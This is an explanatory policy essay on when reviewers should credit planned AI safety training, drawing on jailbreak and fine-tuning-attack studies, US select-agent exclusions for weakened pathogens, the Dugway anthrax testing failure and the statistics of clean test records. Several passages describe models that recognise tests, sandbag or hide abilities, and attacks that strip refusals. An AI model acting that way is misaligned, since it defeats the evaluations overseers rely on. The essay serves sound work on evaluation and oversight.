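# Making credit for planned safety training conditional on tests of the trained model

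## What it means to give safety training credit

Safety training is the part of an AI model's training that is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, lack dangerous abilities, or act as its developer and users intend. Developers plan it before the model exists. A government body, an outside auditor or the company's own risk team may review the danger of a large training run in advance, and the reviewer then has to decide how much to lower the risk estimate because of the planned safety training. That reduction is called credit. Conditional credit is zero until tests of the trained model support it.

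### How developers make a model, and what a reviewer sees first

A large language model uses a network of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. The resulting base model has wide knowledge but does not reliably refuse any kind of request. The developer then trains it on example conversations, including some refusals, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Further stages train the model toward answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Most safety training happens in these later stages. Many developers also put filters around the finished model to block harmful questions or answers, but filters are a separate safeguard and need their own case for credit.

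None of this has happened when a reviewer looks at a proposed run. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could give the public or its home government at that point: the start and end dates, the expected computing power, a description of the pretraining data, the expected level of capability, the plan for monitoring the run, the location and security of the computers, and the teams that will test the result and how many weeks they will have. Some entries can be used to check others, since computing power, data and duration together give a rough forecast of capability. But every entry is an input, a precaution or a forecast, and none describes the safety training. Belfield also acknowledges that perfect prediction is impossible and that surprises can happen mid-run. An outsider with only public documents has less to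 go on, because training data and computing power are among the most opaque topics in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much AI companies disclose.

### Why the recipe does not settle the model

Suppose the reviewer did get a complete recipe, down to the last dataset. It would still leave a lot open. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took 25 pretraining datasets, used three separate pretraining runs on each, and gave every resulting base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. That made 150 models. They then put 3,212 jailbreak prompts to each one, 20 times per prompt. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse.)

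Two models built on one pretraining run were jailbroken by almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. For models from separate runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811, barely above the 0.779 for models trained on different data. It rose just to 0.851 when two runs shared the same random seed, data, code and hardware, and differed only through small, unpredictable variations in the chips' arithmetic. The best attack on one model was also the best on a model from a separate run in only 27% of pairs. So a reviewer could not predict from any plan, however detailed, which jailbreaks will work. The models had at most a billion weights, and commercial models may behave differently, though the gap between models from the same run and models from separate runs appeared at all three sizes tested.

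The order of the training data matters too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) describes an experiment on six copies of a partly pretrained model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens (word fragments) of pretraining, about 1% of what had gone before. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the six scored within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and following instructions. They then went through a round of ordinary, benign preference training. The copy that had finished pretraining on general web text lost 32.2 percentage points of refusal, compared with 24.0 for the copy that had finished on safety text. The difference shrank to almost nothing when the final window was a few hundredths of a percent of prior training, so it may not matter for every commercial model. But both losses were large enough that a refusal test given before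 preference training would have been badly out of date by the end of it.

Results also vary by chance alone. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five models fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds sometimes differed substantially in how harmful their answers were.

### Credit as a number

The arithmetic is short:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − credit)

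Inherent risk is the risk estimated before giving credit for any safeguard, and residual risk is the estimate after giving that credit. Credit runs from 0 (the safeguard does nothing) to 1 (it removes the risk entirely).

Suppose a reviewer estimates a 2% chance that a planned model contributes to a catastrophe in its first year. A credit of 0.9 for safety training reduces that to a residual risk of 0.2%. If the training deserves a credit of only 0.5, the residual risk is actually 1%, five times what the reviewer accepted. The same error in the credit has a proportionally larger effect on residual risk when the credit is high. Lowering the credit from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the residual risk, while lowering it from 0.10 to 0.09 raises the risk by about one percent.

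Companies mostly express this credit in words, and nobody has to state it as a number. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rates the model "high risk" for chemical and biological harm before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. The credit is the difference between the two ratings, and the second rating allowed the release.

### Three rules for granting credit

Under advance credit, the reviewer looks at how similar recipes turned out and grants the new plan a matching reduction before training starts. The best reason for doing this is that past results are informative, and the decision to start a run cannot wait for tests of a model that does not yet exist. Results from Chang and colleagues partly support this. The data recipe explained 49% of the variance between models in how often they broke, although which prompts broke a model depended mainly on the pretraining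 run.

That support is weaker than it looks. The 95% interval around the 49% runs from 12% to 70%. A single model typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from one another. All 150 models had the same safety training, so the 49% measures the influence of pretraining data and cannot show how well anyone could forecast the results of a new safety recipe. Developers do change their recipes. On one jailbreak benchmark, Meta recorded a 25.2% attack success rate against Muse Spark 1.0 and 0.5% against its direct successor. A reviewer who relied on the older model's result would have been far off, in this case by being too cautious.

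Conditional credit starts at zero and changes only with test results from the finished model. The best reason for this comes from the experiments above. Safety properties are specific to each model, so a reviewer should measure them in the model under review. Starting at zero puts the burden of proof on the developer. It doesn't predict that the training will have no effect, which hardly anyone believes of refusal training. The rule also gives developers a reason to test, because a convincing test is the only way to earn credit, whereas testing can only reduce credit given in advance.

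The weak point of making credit conditional on tests is the tests themselves. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It cites a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to users who asked in Morse code, a flaw that was discovered only after release.

A stricter reviewer gives safety training no credit, whatever the tests show, because an attacker may remove its effects. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and further training can remove refusals. Every attacker can do this to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and a thief can do it to a closed model after stealing the weights. This is a good argument only about attackers who will have the weights. Someone who can reach the model only through a company's website has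 to get past the refusals as they stand, unless the company also sells fine-tuning as a service.

### The tests, and the route to harm each one covers

Much of the quarrel between these rules goes away once the reviewer splits the risk by route and asks for separate evidence on each.

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is an attempt by people or other models to make a model misbehave through its inputs. It covers misuse through an interface, where attackers can type anything but cannot access the weights.

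In a fine-tuning attack test, testers train the model further to measure whether they can undo its safety training and what resources that takes. The test covers cases where the developer has published the model's weights or a thief has stolen them.

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do in a dangerous field. For this purpose, it has to work even if the model is sandbagging, meaning underperforming on purpose. It covers the case where a model looks harmless because its ability did not show.

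In the example, suppose that 1.5 percentage points of the 2% risk come from misuse through the interface and 0.5 from stolen weights. The model does well in red-teaming and gets a credit of 0.9 for the interface route, but it fails the fine-tuning attack test and gets no credit for the stolen-weights route. The residual risk is 0.15% plus 0.5%, or 0.65%, more than three times the 0.2% that would result from applying a credit of 0.9 to both routes. The capability evaluation affects the 2% itself, because that estimate would be too low if the model hid its abilities.

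### A conditional review from start to finish

1. The developer files a plan before training. It covers the items on Belfield's list, the intended safety training, the tests the model will face and the result that will count as a pass in each.
2. The reviewer estimates the risk with credit set to zero. Doubt about capability pushes the estimate up. There is a precedent in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026): Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards although testing had found no definitive evidence of the dangerous capability in question, because the company could not rule it out.
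3. The developer sets containment to match that estimate. Containment means protection of the weights against theft, limits on which employees may use the model, and no outside access.
4. The developer trains the model under those conditions.
5. Testers run all three kinds of test on the finished model and compare the results with the thresholds in the plan.
6. The reviewer grants or refuses credit, route by route. How large the credit should be after a pass is a statistical question and depends on how hard the testers tried.
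7. The reviewer recalculates the residual risk, and whoever has the authority decides whether to release the model, restrict it or keep it contained.

Step 3 makes the developer pay for security as if the safety training were worthless. This is accurate for most of the run, even if it can look harsh, because safety training comes late. A thief who copies the weights during pretraining gets a model that has had little or none of it.

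The early steps are also the least familiar in practice. Developers usually assess risk shortly before release. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice ties its risk process to major deployment decisions.

Step 5 is useful only if nobody can change the threshold after seeing the score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a published reporting standard. None of the reports specified concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions about the model's chemical and biological capabilities. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI uses indicative thresholds internally, but neither explained how different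 scores would have led to a different overall conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reason to weigh the evidence as a whole, and they ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, but a reviewer who grants credit for a pass needs something firmer.

The plan has to specify the format of the test as well as the threshold score. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test with one right answer per question. On a version that required every correct answer to each question, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, an improvement that a threshold on the easier version would not have detected.

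A pass also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Meta seems to follow this rule. When it gave Muse Spark a mode with more reasoning time, its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* kept the "high risk" rating for the model without safeguards, and Meta confirmed the lower residual rating only after checking that the existing safeguards still worked in the new mode.

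### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Tests of a model without its safeguards inform the estimate of inherent risk, and tests with the safeguards on inform the estimate of residual risk. A reader needs both sets of results to work out the credit from the formula. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) makes the practical case for publishing both. Good results with safeguards on may come from a model that knows too little to be dangerous, in which case they don't show whether the same safeguards would hold on a more capable successor. Results without safeguards show how bad things get if the safeguards fail, but not how likely they are to fail.

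They tried this on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge using chemistry questions too bland to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone building a weapon. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each got 70 to 75% of the questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A reviewer who gives safeguards no credit would rate the two alike, which seems wrong for models that people reach only through an interface. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it got only 45% of the questions right, so the theft of o1's weights would matter more. The cut-offs were arbitrary, as the exercise's designers say, and the results are more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how safe these models are.

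Their survey of company disclosures found that most developers published one kind of result or the other. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) allows a later check. The non-profit compiled information on company practices up to June 3, 2026, including whether developers reported dangerous-capability tests on versions with refusals removed or reduced, the "before" half of the pair.

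| Developer | Published results, survey by Bowen and colleagues | Tests without refusals, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Both, for o1; none yet for o3 | Yes (GPT-5.5) |
| Anthropic | Before only (Claude 3.5) | Yes (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Google DeepMind | After only (Gemini 1.5) | Not listed (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Meta | One vague statement (Llama 3.1) | Yes (Muse Spark) |
| xAI | Not covered | Yes (Grok 4.1) |
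| Alibaba | Basic, after only (Qwen-2.5) | Not mentioned (Qwen 3.5 Max) |
| DeepSeek | None (R1) | Not mentioned (V4) |
| Z.ai | Not covered | Not mentioned (GLM 5) |
| Mistral | Not covered | Not mentioned (Mistral Large 3) |

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), testing models before safeguards were applied was still one of the practices that set OpenAI apart. A year later, four of the nine companies reported some version of it, and Meta had changed the most. The index relies on what companies choose to publish, so a company with no reported test may still have run one.

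Even a developer that publishes results with and without safeguards may not have isolated the effect of safety training. Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 uses three versions of the model: one without refusal training, one with refusal training but no surrounding filters, and the full product with filters. Meta calls the second version "unmitigated", although it has been through refusal training. The difference in results between the first two versions reflects the training, and the difference between the last two reflects the filters. If a company published results for only the first and last versions, a reviewer couldn't tell whether to credit the training or the filters.

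## How pathogen regulators credit weakened strains only on test data

Biologists can weaken a dangerous microbe, for instance by deleting a gene it needs to cause disease. They call the result an attenuated strain. Laboratories would like to work with that strain without the security rules that apply to the original, so a regulator has to decide how far the weakening justifies relaxing those rules. For more than twenty years, the United States has made credit for the weakening conditional on test data.

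The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer the most dangerous microbes and toxins, including those that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. Under the regulation, *Select Agents and Toxins* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its rules), a listed microbe stays listed after genetic modification, so a weakened strain starts with no credit. According to the program's *FAQ*, the strain stays under the full rules until the program grants a request to exclude it.

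### What an applicant has to show

The legal standard is general, requiring that the strain not pose a severe threat to public health and safety. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Exclusion Guidance Document* lists the evidence an applicant should supply. *Review of Requests to Exclude Attenuated Strains of Select Agents*, by Smith, Gangadharam and colleagues at the CDC, gives examples.

The applicant first identifies the mutation and shows that it is known to weaken the microbe. The rules exempt all plague strains that lack a particular plasmid, a piece of DNA separate from the chromosome, because losing it weakens them irreversibly.

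The applicant then measures in animals how much virulence, the ability to cause disease, the strain has lost. In one test, mice received a plague strain with three deleted genes at 4,000 to 6,800 times the dose of ordinary plague that kills half of them, and every mouse survived. Applicants can also compare the strain with a harmless relative. A mutant of *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, a bacterium on the list, was about 100,000 times less virulent in hamsters than its parent, which made it as weak as a related species that the programme does not regulate.

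Microbes also mutate as they multiply, so the applicant needs data showing that the strain rarely reverts to its original virulence. A modified botulinum toxin met this criterion because it differs from the natural form by three amino acids, which makes reversion difficult.

Reversion happens by chance, but someone could also restore virulence on purpose. The guidance lists the difficulty of doing so as a separate criterion, the only one for which Smith and colleagues give no example. The remaining criteria are a history of not causing disease, a way to tell animals exposed to the weakened strain from animals infected with the original, and published papers that support the methods.

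The general guidance sets no minimum for any of this. Reviewers judge the choice and number of animals case by case, so applicants have no pass threshold to aim for.

### Who decides, and when an exclusion lapses

A committee of federal experts reviews each request using data that the applicant provides. Its members come from CDC, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Food and Drug Administration and the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and Defense. They recommend that the programme grant the request, deny it or wait for more information, and the director of CDC's select agent division decides. If the microbe also threatens animals, the Department of Agriculture has to agree.

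An applicant whose request is denied can ask the Secretary of Health and Human Services to reconsider, and must set out the facts and reasoning that show the decision was wrong. The Secretary must answer in writing with reasons.

An exclusion has no expiry date, but it lapses for any version of the strain in which someone has restored or enhanced virulence. The full rules then apply again, including advance approval for certain experiments. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* records two such cases. In 2003 the programme excluded a laboratory strain of *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever. Twenty years later it ruled that a version with one gene restored to its original form was a select agent, because that version could infect guinea pigs. In December 2024 it did the same for altered versions of a vaccine strain of Junín virus, which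 causes Argentine haemorrhagic fever. That ruling covers a virus with either of two reversions, although a study the programme cites found that both are needed to restore virulence. Both parent strains kept their exclusions.

### The record from 2003 to 2017

Smith and colleagues counted 79 requests over fifteen years. The programme approved 60 and denied 19, most often because the data on attenuation or toxicity were insufficient. It approved a larger share of requests for weakened microbes (50 of 63) than for modified toxins (10 of 16). All six refusals for toxins were due to insufficient toxicity data, and in some cases the applicant had supplied no animal data. A typical refusal therefore meant that the applicant had not provided enough evidence, and the strain or toxin may well have been harmless.

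The 76% approval rate includes thirteen approvals made on a single day in December 2017, all for the same gene deletion in strains of two *Burkholderia* species. Without them the rate is 47 out of 66, or 71%. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FSAP Annual Report 2017 ERRATUM* lists only four requests for that year, while the CDC review lists fifteen. Counting the thirteen as one request per species would reduce fifteen to four. Applicants also choose which strains to submit, and presumably hold back the weak cases. Most importantly, Smith and colleagues counted decisions but did not follow the excluded strains to see whether any had caused harm, so the record doesn't show how often the committee was right.

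The exclusion process shows that a regulator can withhold credit until it sees test data without stopping research. By the end of 2017, at least one strain or subtype had been excluded for 20 of the 46 agents and toxins CDC regulated. Universities made up about a third of registered institutions but had filed 80% of the exclusion requests.

### One strain from start to finish

*Francisella tularensis* causes tularemia, which is often fatal when people inhale the most virulent form. Both the United States and the Soviet Union developed it as a weapon. In *Modern Development and Production of a New Live Attenuated Bacterial Vaccine*, Conlan, Sjöstedt and colleagues (2021) describe how they made a weakened vaccine strain and got it removed from the select agent list.

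They made 60 mutants and found one that protected mice better than the existing live vaccine. It lacked almost all of a gene called *clpB*. Putting the gene back restored full virulence, which confirmed that the deletion had weakened the strain.

They then compared the mutant with the existing vaccine strain, which was already off the list and had a history of use in people. The mutant killed fewer mice when given through the nose. Mice with almost no immune system eventually died of either strain, but lived longer with the mutant. Guinea pigs died only at very large doses.

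To test for reversion, the team passed the mutant through mice five times and grew it on culture plates ten times. Mice given 10,000 of the resulting bacteria all survived. The team also grew the mutant alongside a different weakened strain that still had *clpB*, to see whether the two would exchange genes and produce a dangerous hybrid. Mice given 100 million bacteria from that mixture survived.

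To check that the test could detect dangerous bacteria, the team added 50 fully virulent ones to the same mixture. Fifty of these bacteria alone would normally kill every mouse, but about 35% of the mice given the spiked mixture survived, possibly because the huge excess of harmless bacteria had set off an immune response. The test could therefore detect 50 virulent bacteria among 100 million, although the survival of a single mouse would not rule them out.

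The programme excluded the strain in November 2014. The strain could still kill at high doses. Rats survived a billion bacteria under the skin's surface, but ten billion killed them all. Its virulence could also change. When the team grew it in a different broth for large-scale production, fewer mice survived the 10,000-bacteria dose. Conlan and colleagues call the change subtle and its significance unclear, and they switched to another broth.

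### Dugway: when the test itself was too weak

Dead microbes are also exempt. Laboratories kill anthrax spores with gamma radiation so that others can use them to develop detectors and treatments without registering with the programme. The exemption depends on a viability test, in which staff try to grow microbes from the treated sample.

The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah was the Defense Department's main supplier. In May 2015, a private company competing for a contract to supply detection equipment tested its sample before using it, and live anthrax grew. According to *Opening Statement* (Hassell, 2015), the Pentagon's testimony to Congress that July, four military laboratories then retested their remaining 96 batches and found live spores in 17. All 17 came from Dugway, which had 33 batches left to test.

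The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) found that the laboratory at Dugway had produced 86 lots of anthrax since 2004 and issued a "death certificate" for each after a viability test detected no live spores. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, later put the total at 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. The samples were liquid and contained few live spores, and 31 people took preventive treatment.

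A Pentagon review panel concluded that the central failure was in the testing more than in the radiation, according to *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, a report from the infectious-disease research centre CIDRAP. The panel noted that Dugway tested only 5% of each sample, the smallest share at any of the four laboratories. If ten live spores were scattered at random through a batch, a 5% sample would contain none about 60% of the time. Staff also began testing very soon after irradiation, and injured spores can take a long time to start growing, so some may have been alive but dormant when the test ended. The Army investigators could not rule out that spores had repaired themselves in storage, so they could not say whether the newer CDC test that found the live spores would have detected them when Dugway did its testing.

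There were warnings that irradiation did not always kill the spores. According to BuzzFeed, Dugway officials first told investigators that spores survived it 2 to 3% of the time, while the Pentagon's review put the figure at 21%. Inspectors came every two or three years and checked written procedures and the building's condition, but did not review how staff produced the samples. The Army also found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly prepared the records behind the death certificates. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified 21 incidents of incomplete inactivation at various laboratories between 2003 and 2015, of which the Select Agent Program had originally found only 10.

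New rules followed in January 2017 (Federal Register, 2017). A laboratory now has to confirm its inactivation procedure with data from a viability test, and under Federal Select Agent Program guidance it must generate those data itself. A procedure that works on one strain does not automatically count for another. If some strains are known to be more resistant to the treatment, the laboratory has to validate the procedure on those too.

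The change closed only one gap. Once a laboratory has validated the procedure, it may check only some of the later samples, depending on the risk. It has to report a failure only if it cannot establish the cause. The definition of a viability test still requires proof that the material is free of all live agent. The Army investigators had already objected that this is statistically unattainable, because the only sure way to prove it is to use up the whole batch in testing.

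### Judging an experiment before it happens

An exclusion request concerns a strain that already exists. A separate government policy reviews plans for experiments that might create something dangerous. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on July 20, 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Such research makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, and could have serious consequences for society.

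Research that might lead there can still get funding, after a review:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project could fall under the definition.
2. If it could, the scientist and a review group at the institution assess the risks and benefits. They also write a risk mitigation plan, which covers changes to the experiment and safeguards such as limits on access to the laboratory.
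3. An independent third-party review body examines the assessment and the plan, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, if practicable within 90 days.
4. If the agency funds the project, the scientist must follow the approved plan, and the institution checks at least once a year.
5. If the work may have crossed the line into prohibited research, the scientist halts it immediately and notifies the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

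A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose its current funding and up to five years of eligibility. "Third-party" here means independent of the applicant. Federal agencies set up the body, and its members include officials, who must have no conflicts of interest.

In AI training terms, this is advance credit with a tripwire. The reviewers accept planned safeguards before anyone has tested the result, because testing it would require creating the hazard. If the reviewers were wrong, step 5 limits the damage only if the scientist notices the mistake.

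So far the policy has mainly halted research. It gave agencies until October 18 to create the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions. NIH said in a late July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until its own requirements were ready. By early December there was no sign of a public notice that either the review body or the guidance was in place. The policy covers only federally funded work and institutions that receive federal money for life sciences. It does not change the select agent rules, and so does not change the exclusion process.

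The July policy governs whether to start work, and the exclusion process governs whether to relax containment afterwards. A large training run involves both decisions. The conditional review described earlier already keeps the model contained until test results are in, and a reviewer could add the July policy's duty to halt and report during the run.

### From strains to models

Most of the exclusion criteria have a counterpart among tests of AI models.

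| Evidence about a strain | Closest evidence about a model |
|---|---|
| A known mutation that weakens it | An account of what safety training changed inside the model |
| Animals survive very large doses | Red-teaming with a large attacker budget (the attempts, time and money allowed), and capability evaluations |
| Virulence rarely returns by chance | Repeat tests after ordinary further training |
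| Virulence is hard to restore on purpose | A fine-tuning attack test |
| Exclusion lapses if virulence returns | Credit goes back to zero if a changed model fails |

The first row is the weakest match. A geneticist can prove that a deleted gene mattered by putting it back. An AI developer can describe the training recipe, but the results from Chang and colleagues suggest that this is a poor substitute for knowing the mechanism. This is a reason to credit models one at a time, as the programme did with the thirteen *Burkholderia* strains, rather than grant exclusions to a whole class, like the one for plague strains without the plasmid.

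Reversion also looks like a bigger problem for models than for vaccines. A good vaccine strain rarely reverts, but benign further training was enough to weaken refusals in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. Deliberately reversing the safety training may be even easier.

A more serious difference is that some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, and a bacterium cannot. A strain's properties can depend on its surroundings, as when the tularemia strain became somewhat more virulent in a different broth, but a strain cannot hold back because it is being tested. A model that recognised a test might behave well only until the test ended. A larger sample or a longer wait would have helped at Dugway, but would not necessarily help with a model that is sandbagging.

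Animal tests also have a much longer record of comparison with human outcomes than AI evaluations do. In one type of laboratory rat, about 500 bacteria of the most dangerous form of tularemia kill half the animals, while it takes about 5 million of a close relative that rarely makes healthy people ill, so the order of danger is the same in rats and people. Conlan and colleagues compared their mutant with the existing tularemia vaccine, for which there were decades of human data. AI evaluations are only a few years old, and there is no comparable set of known outcomes to show that a model that does better in a test will do less harm in the world.

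The lapse rule works only if someone can enforce it. A laboratory that restores virulence to an excluded strain comes back under the select agent rules and can lose its registration or face penalties. A developer can apply the same rule to a model on its own servers by withdrawing the model until it passes the tests again. The rule would have little force for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies and may never learn who has changed them.

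## What passing a test can show, in numbers

Suppose testers put 3,000 harmful requests to a newly trained model and it refuses all of them. The model may be safe, or it may comply with about one in 5,000 such requests and happen not to have done so during the test. To decide how much credit to give, a reviewer has to work out which failure rates the result makes implausible and how much it should change the opinion they held before the test.

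### What a clean record rules out

If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and every request is an independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set that chance to 5%, solve for p, and for large n the answer is

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a reviewer who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can have 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains for self-driving cars, this means that if the true failure rate were above 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the model's failure rate is that low. That probability also depends on what the reviewer believed before the test.

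If a model fails on 0.1% of attempts, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A service that receives a million such attempts daily would average a thousand failures a day.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same bound to public safety benchmarks. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 harmful prompts, so a run with no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still have a 59% chance of passing every prompt. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Benchmarks the size of AdvBench are adequate for detecting more common failures, since a model that fails once in 100 requests would pass every prompt only 0.5%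 of the time.

### Why attackers break the independence assumption

An attacker can read each refusal, change the wording of the prompt and keep whatever seemed to help. The chance of success on the five-hundredth try may then be far above 0.1%, and a prompt that works once may keep working for everyone who copies it. Dependence between tries can also favour the defender, since someone who sends the same hopeless prompt 1,000 times has much less than a 63% chance of success. The 63% figure is useful as a warning about how risk grows over many tries, but it doesn't reliably predict how any particular attacker will do.

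Testers who imitate adaptive attackers run fewer trials than they might think. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. If ten independent campaigns all fail, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the next one has less than a 26% chance of success. The bound is loose, but it applies to the chance that a determined campaign gets through, which is what a reviewer cares about.

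Fixed prompts have a milder version of the problem, because test writers often produce many variations on one idea. If 3,000 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family, a standard correction that Kaur uses divides the sample size by 3.4. The test is equivalent to roughly 880 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Even the higher bound assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive in real use. If they don't, a clean result puts no limit on failures there. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

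What a test can show also depends on whether an attacker loses progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests that split a dangerous task into stages and start an AI agent at each stage in turn. Suppose an agent fails all ten tries at each of four stages. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 185 attempts, where each try at a single stage counts as one attempt. If the agent keeps the stages it has already passed, the same record supports the claim for only 10 attempts. Both results hold only if the agent's chance of passing each stage is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test does not check this.

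### Adding the track record

The confidence bound leaves out what the reviewer already knew about similar training recipes. The reviewer can include that knowledge with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. We call a model sound if its safety training works well enough to deserve the credit claimed for it. Suppose the track record gives the new model a 0.6 probability of being sound.

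One possible source for that number is the past record of the development method. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far a method's past success supports the next product. For someone with no prior knowledge of the success rate, s successes in n attempts give a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. Five out of five give only 0.86, and two out of three give 0.6. Littlewood and Strigini thought the formula was probably too generous, because it treats the new product as another draw from the same population, and nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A reviewer of a new safety recipe has the same difficulty, and also has to know which of the earlier models really were sound.

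Now suppose a sound model passes the test with probability 0.95 and an unsound one with probability 0.3. After a pass,

P(sound) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.57 / 0.69 ≈ 0.83

If unsound models pass with probability 0.9, perhaps because they can tell they are being tested, the denominator becomes 0.93 and the probability that a model is sound given that it passed becomes 0.61. The developer would report the same pass in either case.

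Under conditional credit, the reviewer can still use the track record, but only after a test. Suppose sound training removes 90% of the risk and unsound training removes none. The credit after a pass on the good test is 0.83 × 0.9, or about 0.74. After a pass on the weak test it is 0.55, compared with 0.54 from the track record alone, so waiting for the weak test does little more than delay credit that the reviewer could have given in advance.

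The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how much more likely sound models are to pass than unsound ones. In a red-teaming example from Kaur, one type of campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails to break a model, that result is as informative as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure would be for deciding between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. If the campaign still breaks 90% of unsafe models but also breaks 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failed campaign of the first type. A reviewer can therefore learn little about the quality of a test from a high attack success rate alone.

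To learn how often unsafe models pass a test, testers need a positive control, which is a model they already know to be unsafe. The tularemia team did the equivalent when it added 50 virulent bacteria to its sample. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how the test performs on them. The control can still mislead testers if the model under review recognises when it is being tested and the control does not.

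Reviewers will often be unable to defend exact figures. Engineers developed conservative Bayesian inference for safety-critical software. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, then calculates with the least favourable assumptions that fit those beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) adds that the least favourable assumptions depend on the claim and on the results. In the example, a reviewer who can say only that the prior lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and that unsound models pass between 30% and 50% of the time, would use 0.5 for both. A pass would then raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.66.

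### Several tests, or several tries

The table continues the example, always from a prior of 0.6.

| Result | Chance if sound | Chance if unsound | Probability that the model is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes one test | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Fails one test | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Passes three independent tests | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Passes three tests with a shared weakness | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
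| Passes within three tries, failures unreported | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Passes within ten tries, failures unreported | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Fails twice, then passes, all reported | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Three independent passes are strong evidence because an unsound model would have to pass by luck three times. For the row with a shared weakness, suppose that one unsound model in five recognises every test and behaves well throughout, while the other four pass each test 12.5% of the time. Any single test still lets through 30% of unsound models, so studying the tests one at a time would not reveal the weakness. But adding the second and third tests lowers that share only to about 20%.

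Passing more tests of the same kind eventually lowers the probability that the model is sound. After ten passes in a row, that probability is down to 0.82, because a sound model has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten tests, while a model that recognises them all has no chance of failing. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a similar pattern in conventional software. As failure-free tests accumulate, an assessor who assumes the tests are independent approaches certainty, while the confidence of an assessor who doubts this rises and then falls towards zero.

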